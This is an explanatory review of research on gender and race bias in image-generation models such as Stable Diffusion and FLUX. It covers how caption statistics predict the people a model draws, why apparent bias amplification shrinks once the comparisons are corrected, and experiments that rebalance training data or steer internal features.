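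Captions also differed in tone. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a program that uses a list of positive and negative words. Excluding captions scored as neutral, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. A trained classifier confirmed the gender difference. A hate-speech detector instead flagged more captions for women as hateful, partly because it was built to recognise hatred of women and partly because it reacted to pornographic captions.

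The tone of captions might explain why prompts for negative emotions produce more men. If unpleasant words mostly accompany pictures of men, a model could learn to associate "a sad person" with men. Girrbach and colleagues say that their findings explain earlier observations of this kind, but they didn't generate images of emotions to test this. A caption can also be negative without describing how the people in the picture feel. For example, everyone may be smiling in a picture captioned "Troops return from war". A better test would count the men and women who appear with "sad", "angry" and "afraid" separately, then compare each count with the images a model generates for that word.

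### How well do the counts predict the images?

Girrbach and colleagues compared gender in the training data with gender in generated images. They took 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and generated 100 images of each with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and another 100 with version 1.4. Each of the 742,000 images showed one person whom a program could label as a man or a woman.

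For each word, they also found the LAION-400M captions that contained it and kept those whose pictures showed only men or only women. The share of women in these pictures measures co-occurrence, which is how often a word appears with a group. They dropped words with fewer than 100 captions and fitted a straight line to the rest:

share of women generated = a + b × share of women in the data

The fit had an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. R² is the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for:

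R² = 1 − (variance of the line's errors / variance of the generated shares)

Twelve CLIP models trained on LAION-400M gave broadly similar results, though these varied somewhat with the test pictures and the word list. Girrbach and colleagues summarise the results by saying that co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias.

The 60 to 70% figure means that someone who knows how often a word appears with women can predict fairly well whether the model will draw more women for it than for other words. Individual predictions can still be far off. If the generated shares had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the line's prediction errors would have a standard deviation of 18 points. The figure doesn't mean that 60 to 70% of stereotyped images come from the data, or that balancing the data would remove that much of the bias.

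R² is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every word. A model that always drew 20 percentage points fewer women than the data contained would have an R² of 1, because the constant a would absorb the difference. Stable Diffusion seems to have a similar error, since it drew mostly men for many words that appeared mostly with women. Moderate skews in the data also tended to become extreme in the images, which gives an S-shaped curve, but fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points.

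A correlation this strong makes it likely that the captions matter, but it doesn't prove they cause the skew. OpenAI trained CLIP, Stable Diffusion's text encoder, on a different, private collection. If both collections reflect the same stereotypes, the encoder could cause some of the skew, and the counts from LAION-400M would predict it just as well. The counts also come from data that only resembles what the two Stable Diffusion models trained on, which was parts of the larger LAION-5B. Both models date from 2022, and repeating the test on a newer one would require its training captions or a close substitute, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

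The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. If about 7% of the people are Black, a word that appears in 100 captions would appear with about seven Black people and fewer from every other minority, so a couple of extra pictures would greatly change the measured association. Girrbach and colleagues suggest studying race by training models on rebalanced data.

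### Associations at second hand

Indirect association, in which a word picks up a skew from the words and things it appears with, may account for some of the variation that the line does not. Suppose a collection has only a few pictures of glaciologists, and half of them show women. If their captions often include "expedition" and "summit", which mostly accompany pictures of men elsewhere in the collection, a model could still learn to draw glaciologists as men.

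Research on text distinguishes the same two kinds of link. First-order association means that two words appear together, and second-order that they appear with the same other words. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) found that first-order links gave the more accurate measure of bias in a body of text. Girrbach and colleagues nonetheless consider second-order links the most promising way to improve their predictions, though they left testing this to future work. Both could be right, because a measure that describes a text well may still miss things that a network learns from it.

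The best evidence so far comes from CLIP models, although these don't generate images. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model may associate pilots with men even if its training data shows male and female pilots equally often, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

Researchers trained more than 150 models, each on a billion picture-caption pairs, using three versions of the data. They left the first version unchanged, removed the correlation between gender and occupation from the second, and in the third also removed the correlation between gender and things that might link it to occupation, such as computers and briefcases. The second version weakened the models' associations between gender and occupations but didn't eliminate them, as one would expect if some of the associations were indirect.

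The third version did worse than the second on occupations, although by this reasoning it should have done better. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra requirements competed with the original one, since no reweighting of the pictures could satisfy all of them at once. If so, the result is weak evidence about how strong indirect associations are. The third version did reduce the models' tendency to favour one gender for pictures unrelated to either. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that, for predictive models, balancing a dataset often fails to remove only the unwanted links, so it helps to work out first which variables influence which.

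### What happens when the data changes?

To test whether training pictures cause a bias, researchers can change the pictures, keep everything else the same and see whether the generated images change. OpenAI did this by accident. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, trained with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on data without violent and sexual pictures. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

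The filter cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, or that the filter was biased. These cuts are too small to explain the result for CEOs. They lower the ratio of women to men by about 9%, which would raise a model's share of men from 70% to 72%. Perhaps the filter removed a much larger share of female CEOs than of women in general, or the model magnified a small change. OpenAI doesn't report the number of images, so it could also have been small.

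OpenAI then compensated for the filtering. It trained a classifier to estimate how likely each remaining picture was to come from the full data rather than the filtered data, and gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had thinned out. After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Because the effect appeared when the data changed and faded when OpenAI corrected for the change, this is good evidence that the data caused it, even without exact counts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for that later model, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

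A test with numbers comes from the company Runway. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 extra training on AI-generated pictures of people at work. They varied the skin tones in the pictures and left ethnicity and gender out of the captions. They then used neutral prompts:

| Extra training pictures | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
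|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| 11,900, all light | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 11,900, all medium | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 11,900, all dark | 13% | 6% | 81% |
| 35,600, evenly mixed | 39% | 26% | 34% |

The captions never mentioned skin, so the model could only have learned the new mix of skin tones from the paired images. The exact percentages are unreliable, because the labelling program matched people's judgement of skin tone only 63.4% of the time. But it labelled every row, and random errors couldn't turn 18% into 81%.

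Gender labels were much more accurate (99.9%), but the results were less consistent. Training on pictures with about equal numbers of men and women raised the share of women the model generated from 31% to 61% when the captions omitted gender and ethnicity, and to 47% when they included them. That fits the idea that captions without gender teach the model to generate a mix of men and women, although the model overshot an even split. The same pictures had much less effect on the newer SDXL, where the share went from 32% to 38% when the captions omitted these details and to 31% when they included them.

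These experiments show that changing the training pictures can change who appears in the output, but balanced pictures don't guarantee balanced output. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, trained a small model from scratch on 36,000 pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among nurses, philosophers and people with no stated job. They represented the captions with word embeddings in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Women made up 59.6% of the model's pictures for "nurse", 44.6% for "philosopher" and 50.4% for "person".

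With only 109 to 139 usable images per word, the figure for philosophers could easily be chance, but the gap between nurses and philosophers probably isn't. The skew is mild compared with Stable Diffusion's, and it must have come from the embeddings, since the pictures were balanced. The embeddings were learned from news articles, so this skew also began in training data, but in text that the image model was not trained on.

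## Does the model exaggerate its training data?

If 20% of the mechanics in the training pictures are women, a model that learned those pictures perfectly should draw a woman about 20% of the time when asked for a mechanic. But researchers often find that the generated images look more skewed than the training data. Seshadri and colleagues call this the bias amplification paradox, and their study of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 is still the best attempt to explain it.

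They measure amplification with a formula from earlier research on image labelling:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Exaggeration can be measured as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the images generated for a job and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The score is positive if the generated images are further from an even split than the training pictures. For "a photo of the face of an engineer", 2.6% of the images from version 1.4 showed women, compared with 20.6% of the training pictures, so the score is 47.4 − 29.4 = 18 points. Nurses went from 88.8% women in the training pictures to 100% in the generated images, which is an 11.2-point increase in a skew toward women. Pilots went from 30.4% to 34.7%, so their score is −4.3, meaning that the model reduced the skew.

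The formula gives odd results when the majority gender differs between the training pictures and the generated ones. Women were 30.2% of the surgeons in the training pictures and 82.5% of those generated with the same wording. The formula counts this as 12.7 points of amplification, although the model reversed the skew. Seshadri and colleagues therefore exclude such jobs, 14 of the 62 for this wording. Putting them back would raise the average only from 10.2 to 10.8 points, but excluding them hides some of the model's largest departures from its data. Supervisors, for example, were 65.2% women in the training pictures but never more than 18.3% in the images from version 1.4. Nobody has a good explanation for these reversals.

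### Captions mention gender when it is unexpected

To find T, Seshadri and colleagues randomly sampled 500 training pictures for each job from those whose captions contained the job title. They compared these with the 500 images they had generated for each job and each of four neutral phrasings. On average, the skew was 12.57 points larger in the images from version 1.4 than in the training pictures.

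But this comparison is between images made from neutral prompts and training images whose captions mostly aren't neutral. In 59.5% of the captions, a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name revealed someone's gender. The model's output for "mechanic" alone depends mainly on the captions that didn't reveal gender.

This matters because captions don't mention gender equally often for men and women. They gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones, presumably because people are more likely to mention what they find surprising. Across jobs, the more women the pictures showed, the less often the captions marked them as women (a correlation of −0.458).

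Suppose a collection has pictures of 800 male and 200 female mechanics, with captions that mention gender at those rates:

| | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Caption gives gender | 240 | 136 | 36.2% |
| Caption leaves it out | 560 | 64 | 10.3% |

A model that reproduced its training data exactly would show women in 10.3% of its images for "a photo of a mechanic", because women make up that share of the training pictures with similar captions. An auditor who compared this with the 20% in the whole collection would calculate |10.3 − 50| − |20 − 50| = 9.7 points of amplification, even though the model had not exaggerated its training data.

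The same calculation works for any job if it is written in odds, meaning the number of women per man:

odds among unmarked captions = odds among all captions × (1 − w) / (1 − m)

Here w and m are the proportions of women and men whose captions give their gender. For the mechanics, this is 0.25 × 0.32 / 0.70 = 0.114, or about 11 women for every 100 men. If captions gave men's gender more often than women's, as they might for nurses, the fraction would be above 1 and the share of women would rise.

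Caption marking therefore skews mostly male jobs further toward men and mostly female jobs further toward women. This may explain part of the S-shaped curve that Girrbach and colleagues found when they compared Stable Diffusion's images with LAION-400M, since their counts included captions that stated the person's gender.

When Seshadri and colleagues removed the marked captions from their comparison, the average amplification fell from 12.57 to 8.66 points, so marking explains just under a third of the apparent effect. Even for mechanics, marking doesn't fully explain the results. Women were 17.6% of the real sample and, by the formula, about 9% among unmarked captions. But the model generated at most 1.6% women for three of the phrasings, and 35.3% for "a photo of a mechanic at work".

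### Captions that resemble the prompt

Captions and prompts also differ in ways unrelated to gendered words. The training captions for "president" included the presidents of Planned Parenthood, a business association and a cricket board. Given "a photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion mostly generated national leaders, often American ones. Nearly all real national leaders have been men, so comparing these images with training data on every kind of president will show amplification even if the model doesn't exaggerate.

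To deal with this, Seshadri and colleagues replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. They measured closeness with SBERT, a separate language model, so that biases in Stable Diffusion's own text encoder wouldn't affect the choice. The new captions for "president" were mostly about heads of state, and those for "teacher" were mostly about people in classrooms.

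These are the amplification scores, in percentage points, for each way of choosing the training pictures. The first five columns are for version 1.4.

| Training captions | "Face of" | "Portrait" | "Smiling" | "At work" | Average | Average, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Gender not given | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
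| Similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Together, the two corrections remove about two-thirds of the amplification. The remainder is small enough to be chance for the "face of" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "portrait" and "at work".

The averages combine jobs where the model exaggerated the skew with jobs where it softened it, so a small average doesn't mean the model matched its data for each job. The set of jobs can also change between rows, because a job drops out when the training images and the generated images have opposite majorities.

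### Using the captions as prompts

The last test removed the mismatch completely. Seshadri and colleagues used the captions from the random sample as prompts, generated ten images for each, and compared those images with the pictures the captions came from. The average amplification was 0.68 points.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the captions gave the person's gender, and the model followed it 98.4% of the time. Almost any competent model would do well on those. On the captions that didn't give gender, which are a harder test, the amplification was 2.05 points. Short neutral prompts produced 8.66 points of amplification when compared with the same pictures, so most of that amplification came from the difference between captions and prompts.

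The model might have memorised the captions along with their pictures. To check, Seshadri and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every caption and repeated the test. The new scores, 0.69 points overall and 2.49 for the unmarked captions, were almost the same as before, so memorised wording is an unlikely explanation.

But a caption without gendered words can still contain hints about gender. The study's examples include a "muscular bearded athlete" and a technician performing a mammogram. Such details help the model draw the right person, and a bare job title doesn't provide them. The result therefore shows that Stable Diffusion reproduces its data well when the prompt is as informative as a caption. It is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when the prompt is only "a portrait photo of a doctor".

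Seshadri and colleagues conclude that models match their training distribution "quite well". That seems right for the caption test but somewhat overstated for the portrait prompts, where half of the original amplification remains after both corrections.

### What could explain the rest?

The text encoder, CLIP, is one possible cause of the amplification, as the experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues with balanced pictures suggests. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't measure its contribution because CLIP's training data is private. Full captions go through the same encoder and produce little amplification, so if CLIP is responsible, its effect must be strongest for short prompts.

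The guidance scale is another candidate, since stronger guidance can increase the skew and Seshadri and colleagues tested only the default setting.

Researchers can also study image models that use neither text nor guidance. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on two labelled collections, one of celebrity faces and one of clothes. They generated 10,000 images at a time and used the same classifier to label these and a set of real pictures, so that its errors would largely cancel when comparing the two sets.

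For clear-cut traits in the face collection, such as being male, being bald or wearing glasses, the share of generated faces with the trait differed from the share of real faces with it by an average of only 0.71 percentage points. For traits that come in degrees, such as looking young or smiling, the average difference was at least 3.25 points. A classifier has to draw a line between "young" and "not young", and many faces fall close to it, so a slight change in how the faces look can move many of them across. An audit of age might therefore report amplification when the model has only made everyone look slightly younger.

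These results suggest that learning to remove noise doesn't by itself inflate a majority. However, smaller models and an older type of image generator matched their training data less closely, so the match depends on how well the model has learned. The experiment also measured only the overall share of men, while amplification in Stable Diffusion concerns the link between men and particular jobs.

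### Why the skew still matters to users

The corrections by Seshadri and colleagues change what researchers should conclude about the model, but not the pictures it produces. They acknowledge that even if caption marking explained all of the apparent exaggeration, someone who typed "a photo of a mechanic" would still get almost no women, and that most people don't write prompts that read like training captions.

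The explanation affects what a developer should do. In the mechanic example, suppose the developer adds 600 pictures of women, all captioned "female mechanic". The collection now has 800 men and 800 women, but the unmarked captions still accompany 560 men and 64 women, so a faithful model would still draw 10.3% women for "mechanic". Deleting the gendered words from the original 1,000 captions would raise the share to 20% without adding any pictures. Adding the pictures and deleting the gendered words from all 1,600 captions would raise it to 50%, but the model would then have no captions to learn the meaning of "female mechanic" from, so a developer would want to keep some of the gendered words.

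Seshadri and colleagues recommend something along these lines, namely rewriting training captions so that they look more like the prompts people use.

### Amplification over what?

Many papers use "amplification" to mean the gap between the images and the real workforce, which can be very different from the gap between the images and the training data. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's "face of" images of CEOs, the share of women was 30.4 percentage points below their share of real American chief executives. But women were only 15.0% of the CEOs in the LAION sample, so the amplification relative to the training data is 12.4 points, before any correction for captions. The other 18 points were already in the data, and a developer who worked only on the model would not remove them.

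Roos and colleagues point out that Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with real-world statistics, so their study couldn't show whether the model had exaggerated its training data or just copied it. Roos and colleagues don't claim to show amplification either. They report how the skew changed with the settings in their tests on "a portrait photo of a lawyer", but finding the right baseline in the training data would have meant repeating Seshadri and colleagues' whole procedure.

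Other authors have been less careful. Smith and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, define amplification as a shift away from the training data. Their example is that Stable Diffusion drew about 10% women for "engineer" when women made up 25% of the training set. The numbers come from the opening figure of Seshadri and colleagues' paper, which also has a third number that the survey omits. Among training pictures whose captions didn't give gender, 10% of the engineers were women, so by that comparison there was no amplification at all. The survey thus presents as a finding the very comparison that the original paper set out to correct. (The figure's numbers are also rough. The paper's full results give 20.6% women in the training pictures and between 0 and 10.6% in the images, depending on the phrasing and the version.)

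If 75% of the doctors in the training data are men, a model that learns to draw 90% men has a higher loss than one that learns to draw 75%. Smith and colleagues also write that the image backbone exaggerates skews to minimise its training objective, but exaggeration would increase the loss.

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues also cited Seshadri and colleagues for the claim that generated images are generally more skewed than the training data. That is true of the raw comparison, but they don't mention that most of the difference disappeared under closer inspection.

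*Fair Diffusion* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion with its training data before Seshadri and colleagues did, and also found the generated images more skewed on average. There were exceptions. Coaches were about as skewed as in the data, and aides were less skewed and had the opposite majority. The study selected training pictures by how well they matched a prompt, without looking at their captions, so it would have included women whose captions called them "female firefighters". Caption marking could therefore have inflated its result too.

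### Newer models and machine-written captions

Researchers can't access the training data of commercial models, so those who report amplification usually compare the models' images with the workforce instead. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4, on 75 job prompts. In stereotypically male jobs, men made up 93.0% of the images and 81.1% of the American workforce. Subtracting the workforce share, rather than the share in the training data, gives 11.9 points of amplification.

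Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes in general, but his figures for stereotypically female jobs show the opposite. Men made up 22.5% of those images and 17.0% of the workforce, so the models understated women's share by about 5.5 points. The models drew too many men in both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs, which counts as amplification only where men were already the majority.

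Newer models also have sources of skew outside the image data. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, image models built on large language models were more skewed than conventional ones, partly because of their built-in system prompts. The skew also grew as the image prompts became more complex. This result and the caption test, in which detailed prompts nearly eliminated amplification, can both be true because amplification is measured relative to the training data. A detailed prompt can produce very skewed images without amplification if the matching training pictures are just as skewed.

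A model trained on generated images can drift as well. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) describes an image model repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output. The mix of men and women in its images changed over the generations, although the initial captions contained no gendered words. In the published example, the share of women rose along with colour saturation, which the paper treats as the cause. Such drift needn't follow a stereotype, so it isn't always amplification.

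The biggest change since Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be in the captions themselves. Developers now often have an AI model write them. *i1* (2026), for example, is a recipe for a fully open image model that uses synthetic captions, and its experiments include writing five for each picture. What this does to the marking effect depends on the captioning model's habits. Take the 800 male and 200 female mechanics again:

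- If the captions give gender for 90% of the men and 90% of the women, the unmarked ones accompany 80 men and 20 women. The share of women stays at 20%, and the marking effect disappears.
- If they read "a mechanic" for men and "a female mechanic" for women, the unmarked ones accompany only men, and the effect is worse than with captions written by people.
- If they always give gender, there are no unmarked captions left, and counting can't predict what the model will draw for "a mechanic".

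Writing several captions for each picture could help, since the same woman might be described as "a mechanic" in one and "a female mechanic" in another.

There doesn't seem to be a direct test of any of this. The closest evidence is Runway's experiment, in which gender-balanced pictures raised the share of women more when the captions left out gender and ethnicity. Those captions treated men and women alike, so the experiment shows that mentioning these traits matters, but not what happens when captions mention gender more often for one sex than the other. An open model such as i1 would allow a proper test. Researchers could count how often its training captions mention the gender of male and female mechanics, use the pictures whose captions don't mention it to predict the share of women, and compare that prediction with the share the model draws.

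## Where inside the model does a neutral word become a particular kind of person?

The text encoder turns the word "nurse" into embeddings, which influence the image backbone at every denoising step. Researchers have found gender associations at both stages. But a network can contain information that has no effect on its output, so finding an association doesn't show that it affects the images. Better evidence comes from changing the association at one stage and checking whether the people in the images change.

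### The text encoder

Prompts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. To test whether "nurse" leans towards men or women, a researcher can compare the neutral prompt with two versions that state the gender:

lean = cos(nurse, male nurse) − cos(nurse, female nurse)

Here cos is cosine similarity, as in the Text-to-Image Association Test. If the two similarities were 0.95 and 0.97, the lean would be −0.02, towards women.

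*FAIRT2V* (2026) measured the gender lean of 16 occupations in the text encoder of text-to-video models, then generated 100 videos for each. The share of men and women in the videos closely tracked the lean of the embeddings. The paper concludes that the text side is the primary source of the bias, but a correlation across occupations can't establish that, because an encoder and a backbone trained on similar web data would learn similar stereotypes anyway.

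The experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues with balanced training pictures is better evidence that embeddings can cause a skew, although they found only a mild one.

Wang and colleagues compared the gender association in the prompt text with that in the finished images. For each occupation, they had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 100 neutral, 100 male and 100 female images and computed their usual association score, which is positive for men and negative for women. They computed the same score from the embeddings of the prompts. For most occupations, the association was stronger in the images. "Computer programmer" went from −0.0039 in the text, a very slight lean towards women, to 0.0186 in the images. Elementary school teachers, librarians and chemists moved further towards women. Chefs leaned towards women in the text but towards men in the images.

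Wang and colleagues call this stereotype amplification, but the sizes of the two scores are hard to compare. Prompts that differ by one word have almost identical embeddings, so the text scores will be small whatever the encoder has learned. The directions are more informative, because some jobs moved towards men and others towards women, and a constant offset between the two scales couldn't produce both. The reversal for chefs is weak evidence on its own, since Wang and colleagues elsewhere describe the chef images as neutral.

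These results suggest that the image backbone also contributes to the bias. Variation between seeds is simpler evidence for this. The encoder produces the same embeddings every time for a given prompt, so if "a photo of a nurse" gives a woman from one seed and a man from another, the difference must arise in the backbone, which started from different noise.

The backbone can also learn the association when the encoder's output carries no gender information. Suppose the encoder gave each job a meaningless code, such as 17 for nurses and 42 for engineers. If 90% of the training pictures with code 17 showed women, the backbone would learn to draw women for that code about 90% of the time. Removing all gender information from the embedding of "nurse" therefore wouldn't guarantee balanced pictures of nurses.

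### Older U-Net models

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) followed neutral prompts through three versions of Stable Diffusion. They took captions containing "person" or "people" from four collections and made two copies of each, replacing the neutral word with "woman" or "man" (or the plural). They also had ChatGPT write sentences about people at work, then made copies with "female" or "male" added. For each set of three prompts, they generated the images from the same starting noise.

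They then measured how similar the neutral version was to the other two at different stages. These are the results for one of the caption collections:

| Stage | SD 1.4, neutral and female | SD 1.4, neutral and male | SD 2.1, neutral and female | SD 2.1, neutral and male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| End of denoising | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.755 | 0.782 |
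| Finished image (CLIP) | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.820 |

The neutral version was closer to the male one at every stage, in all three models and all five sets of prompts. Wu and colleagues summarise this as "person = man" and conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding and persists through generation.

Their own numbers give some reason to doubt that conclusion. In the text embedding, the gap between the male and female similarities is 0.022 for version 1.4 and 0.002 for version 2.1, which uses a different encoder. By the end of denoising, the gaps are almost the same, at 0.028 and 0.027. Similarities from two encoders aren't strictly comparable, but if the text embedding were the main source, a much smaller gap there should lead to a smaller gap in the picture.

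The results also concern the general default for people more than the association with particular jobs, and that default has changed in some later models. Kim and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 lean towards women when given no prompt.

The most distinctive finding of the study is about what surrounds the person. Wu and colleagues used software to list the objects in each image and computed a score for each object:

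score = count in male images / (count in male images + count in female images)

A score of 0.5 means the object was equally common in the male and female images. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, baseball teams scored 0.91 and skateboarders 0.89, while family scored 0.11, salad 0.22 and children 0.31. Some of the largest differences were in clothes, as one would expect. The objects in the neutral images resembled those in the male images more than those in the female images.

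Objects that the model added itself differed significantly between male and female images, while objects that the prompt mentioned mostly did not. Wu and colleagues also checked which of the added objects overlapped with parts of the picture that were strongly linked to a word in the prompt. A picnic basket might overlap with the region for "picnic", whereas the grass behind it might match no word. Both kinds of addition varied with gender, so the association affects the setting as well as the face. For example, the model may put a female nurse in a different room from a male nurse and give her different things to hold.

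The object detector missed many things that people could see, but it rarely detected something that wasn't there. This happened eight times in a check of 346 nouns.

### Editing gender features

Comparing similarities shows where an association is present. Two studies from 2025 went further and used sparse autoencoders to find features related to gender, changed those features, and counted the people in the resulting images.

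In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on the text encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on about 257,000 short biographies covering 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average features of women's biographies from those of men's to get a gender direction. When a prompt named a job, they shifted the embedding of the job word along this direction.

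They tested 83 occupations with ten images each and measured the average share of the more common gender. With ten images per job, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 62%. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, a change that could easily be chance. In SDXL, it fell by just over six points.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the autoencoder to the U-Net's bottleneck, the narrow middle part of the network, and trained a small classifier to predict gender from the features there. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's prediction and strengthened or weakened the most influential ones during generation.

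On four occupations in Stable Diffusion, the distance from an even split fell from 0.564 to 0.046. For two groups, that is roughly a change from 90:10 to 53:47. The same method worked about as well for age but much less well for race, where the distance fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. The choice of features mattered, since picking the most active units barely reduced the gender imbalance on a face generator that takes no prompt.

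The two studies do not establish that the bias is in the U-Net rather than the encoder, because they tested different jobs and made changes of different strengths. The text method also left the other words in the prompt unchanged, including the end marker, whose embedding summarises the whole sentence. Some of the association could have reached the U-Net through them.

Shi and colleagues call the features they found "bias features", which is somewhat misleading. The individual features they examined controlled short hair, moustaches and a sideways pose. A model needs features like these whenever it draws a man, including when the user asks for one. Turning them up produces more male nurses, but it doesn't explain why the word "nurse" activates them so weakly.

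### Diffusion transformers

Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer. Both designs use attention, an operation that lets one part of a network's input affect another. In a U-Net, the image draws on the text through cross-attention, which leaves the prompt's embeddings unchanged. A diffusion transformer divides the image into patches and puts them into the same attention calculation as the words, which is called joint attention. The words and patches affect each other, so after a few layers the representation of "nurse" depends partly on the picture so far.

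Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, looked for the layers that matter most for gender and race in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Their method, causal tracing, starts with two prompts that name the same job but different groups, such as "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". The model generates an image for each from the same seed. It then runs the male prompt again, but at one layer the researchers replace the output for the image patches with the output from the female run. They do this only in the early part of generation, and score the layer by how closely the result resembles the female nurse:

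score = 1 − LPIPS(altered image, image of the female nurse)

LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, so a higher score means a closer match.

A few layers scored higher than the rest, which suggests that the layers do not contribute equally. In FLUX.1-dev, the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. The peaks were less distinct in Stable Diffusion 3, and Chen and colleagues chose the six highest-scoring layers (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). They call these layers "semantic binding hubs".

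Chen and colleagues examined the attention at each hub to work out what the hubs do. In the earliest hubs, attention among the patches is spread across the whole picture, which they interpret as laying out its rough structure. The middle hubs, layer 18 in FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3, draw most strongly on the word that states the gender or race. In the late hubs, attention among the patches becomes widespread again, and they think this carries the trait to the rest of the picture. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev doesn't fit this account, since its attention is weak. They hypothesize that the layers after it process the trait without attention.

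The main problem with applying these results to neutral prompts is that the tracing and the attention analysis both used prompts that stated the trait. The tracing shows how the word "female" changes a picture of a nurse. The word "nurse" alone might affect the picture through the same layers, but it might not. LPIPS also compares whole images, so a layer that controls the composition could score highly because it copies the female nurse's pose and background, regardless of its effect on gender.

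Another of their experiments did include neutral prompts. For each job, they ran Stable Diffusion 3 with three prompts: one neutral, one stating the stereotypical trait and one stating its opposite. They then tracked the representation of each prompt's text through the layers. The neutral text soon became more similar to the stereotypical version than to the opposite one, and stayed that way.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop, in which the prompt pushes the picture towards the stereotype and the picture then pushes the text further the same way. The drift alone doesn't prove this, because the encoder could already have biased the text. But when they altered only the image patches, the text moved towards the opposite trait, which shows that the picture does affect the text. Researchers could measure how much the loop adds to the bias by blocking the patches' influence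 on the words and counting the men and women again.

### Steering the layers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the hub layers changes who appears. For each layer, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the representation of the image towards a chosen group. The training used pairs of prompts with the group stated. During the early part of generation, they add the vector to the image patches:

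new features = old features + α × steering vector

The strength of the push is α. The result is then rescaled to its original size to keep it within the range the model normally handles.

They tested this on 100 occupations that they hadn't used to find the layers or train the vectors, with six seeds for each. The score runs from 0, when every image shows the same group, to 1, when all groups are equally common. With two groups, it is twice the share of the less common one.

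| | FLUX.1-dev, before | FLUX.1-dev, after | Stable Diffusion 3, before | Stable Diffusion 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.084 | 0.600 | 0.113 | 0.597 |
| Race | 0.164 | 0.489 | 0.176 | 0.656 |
| Gender and race combined | 0.135 | 0.556 | 0.156 | 0.494 |

The less common gender in FLUX.1-dev's images therefore rose from about 4% to 30%. This may be closer to balance than it looks. If the score is an average over jobs with six images each, a model that picked men and women at random would score only about 0.69. DeepFace assigned the labels, but its errors are unlikely to have produced a change this large.

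Steering gender in Stable Diffusion 3 lowered an automatic image quality score only slightly, from 0.749 to 0.739, but steering gender and race together lowered it to 0.670. Steering gender more strongly raised the balance score slightly, to 0.621, but reduced quality to 0.656. The method adds 0.056 seconds per image. On 200 everyday captions, it barely changed the quality of the images or how well they matched the text, and it still improved balance on 50 scenes that were more complex.

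For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried a method that removes demographic information from the prompt's embedding and leaves the backbone unchanged. It raised the gender score only to 0.236 in FLUX.1-dev and 0.173 in Stable Diffusion 3. This fits the argument that a backbone can keep an association after the encoder has lost it, although the method may not have removed all of the information.

The results are less convincing evidence that the hubs are special. When the team steered randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score still rose from 0.113 to 0.430, about two-thirds of the improvement from steering the hubs. The proportions for race and for the combined groups were similar. This makes sense because each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later layers use, so a push towards "female" can take effect from many layers.

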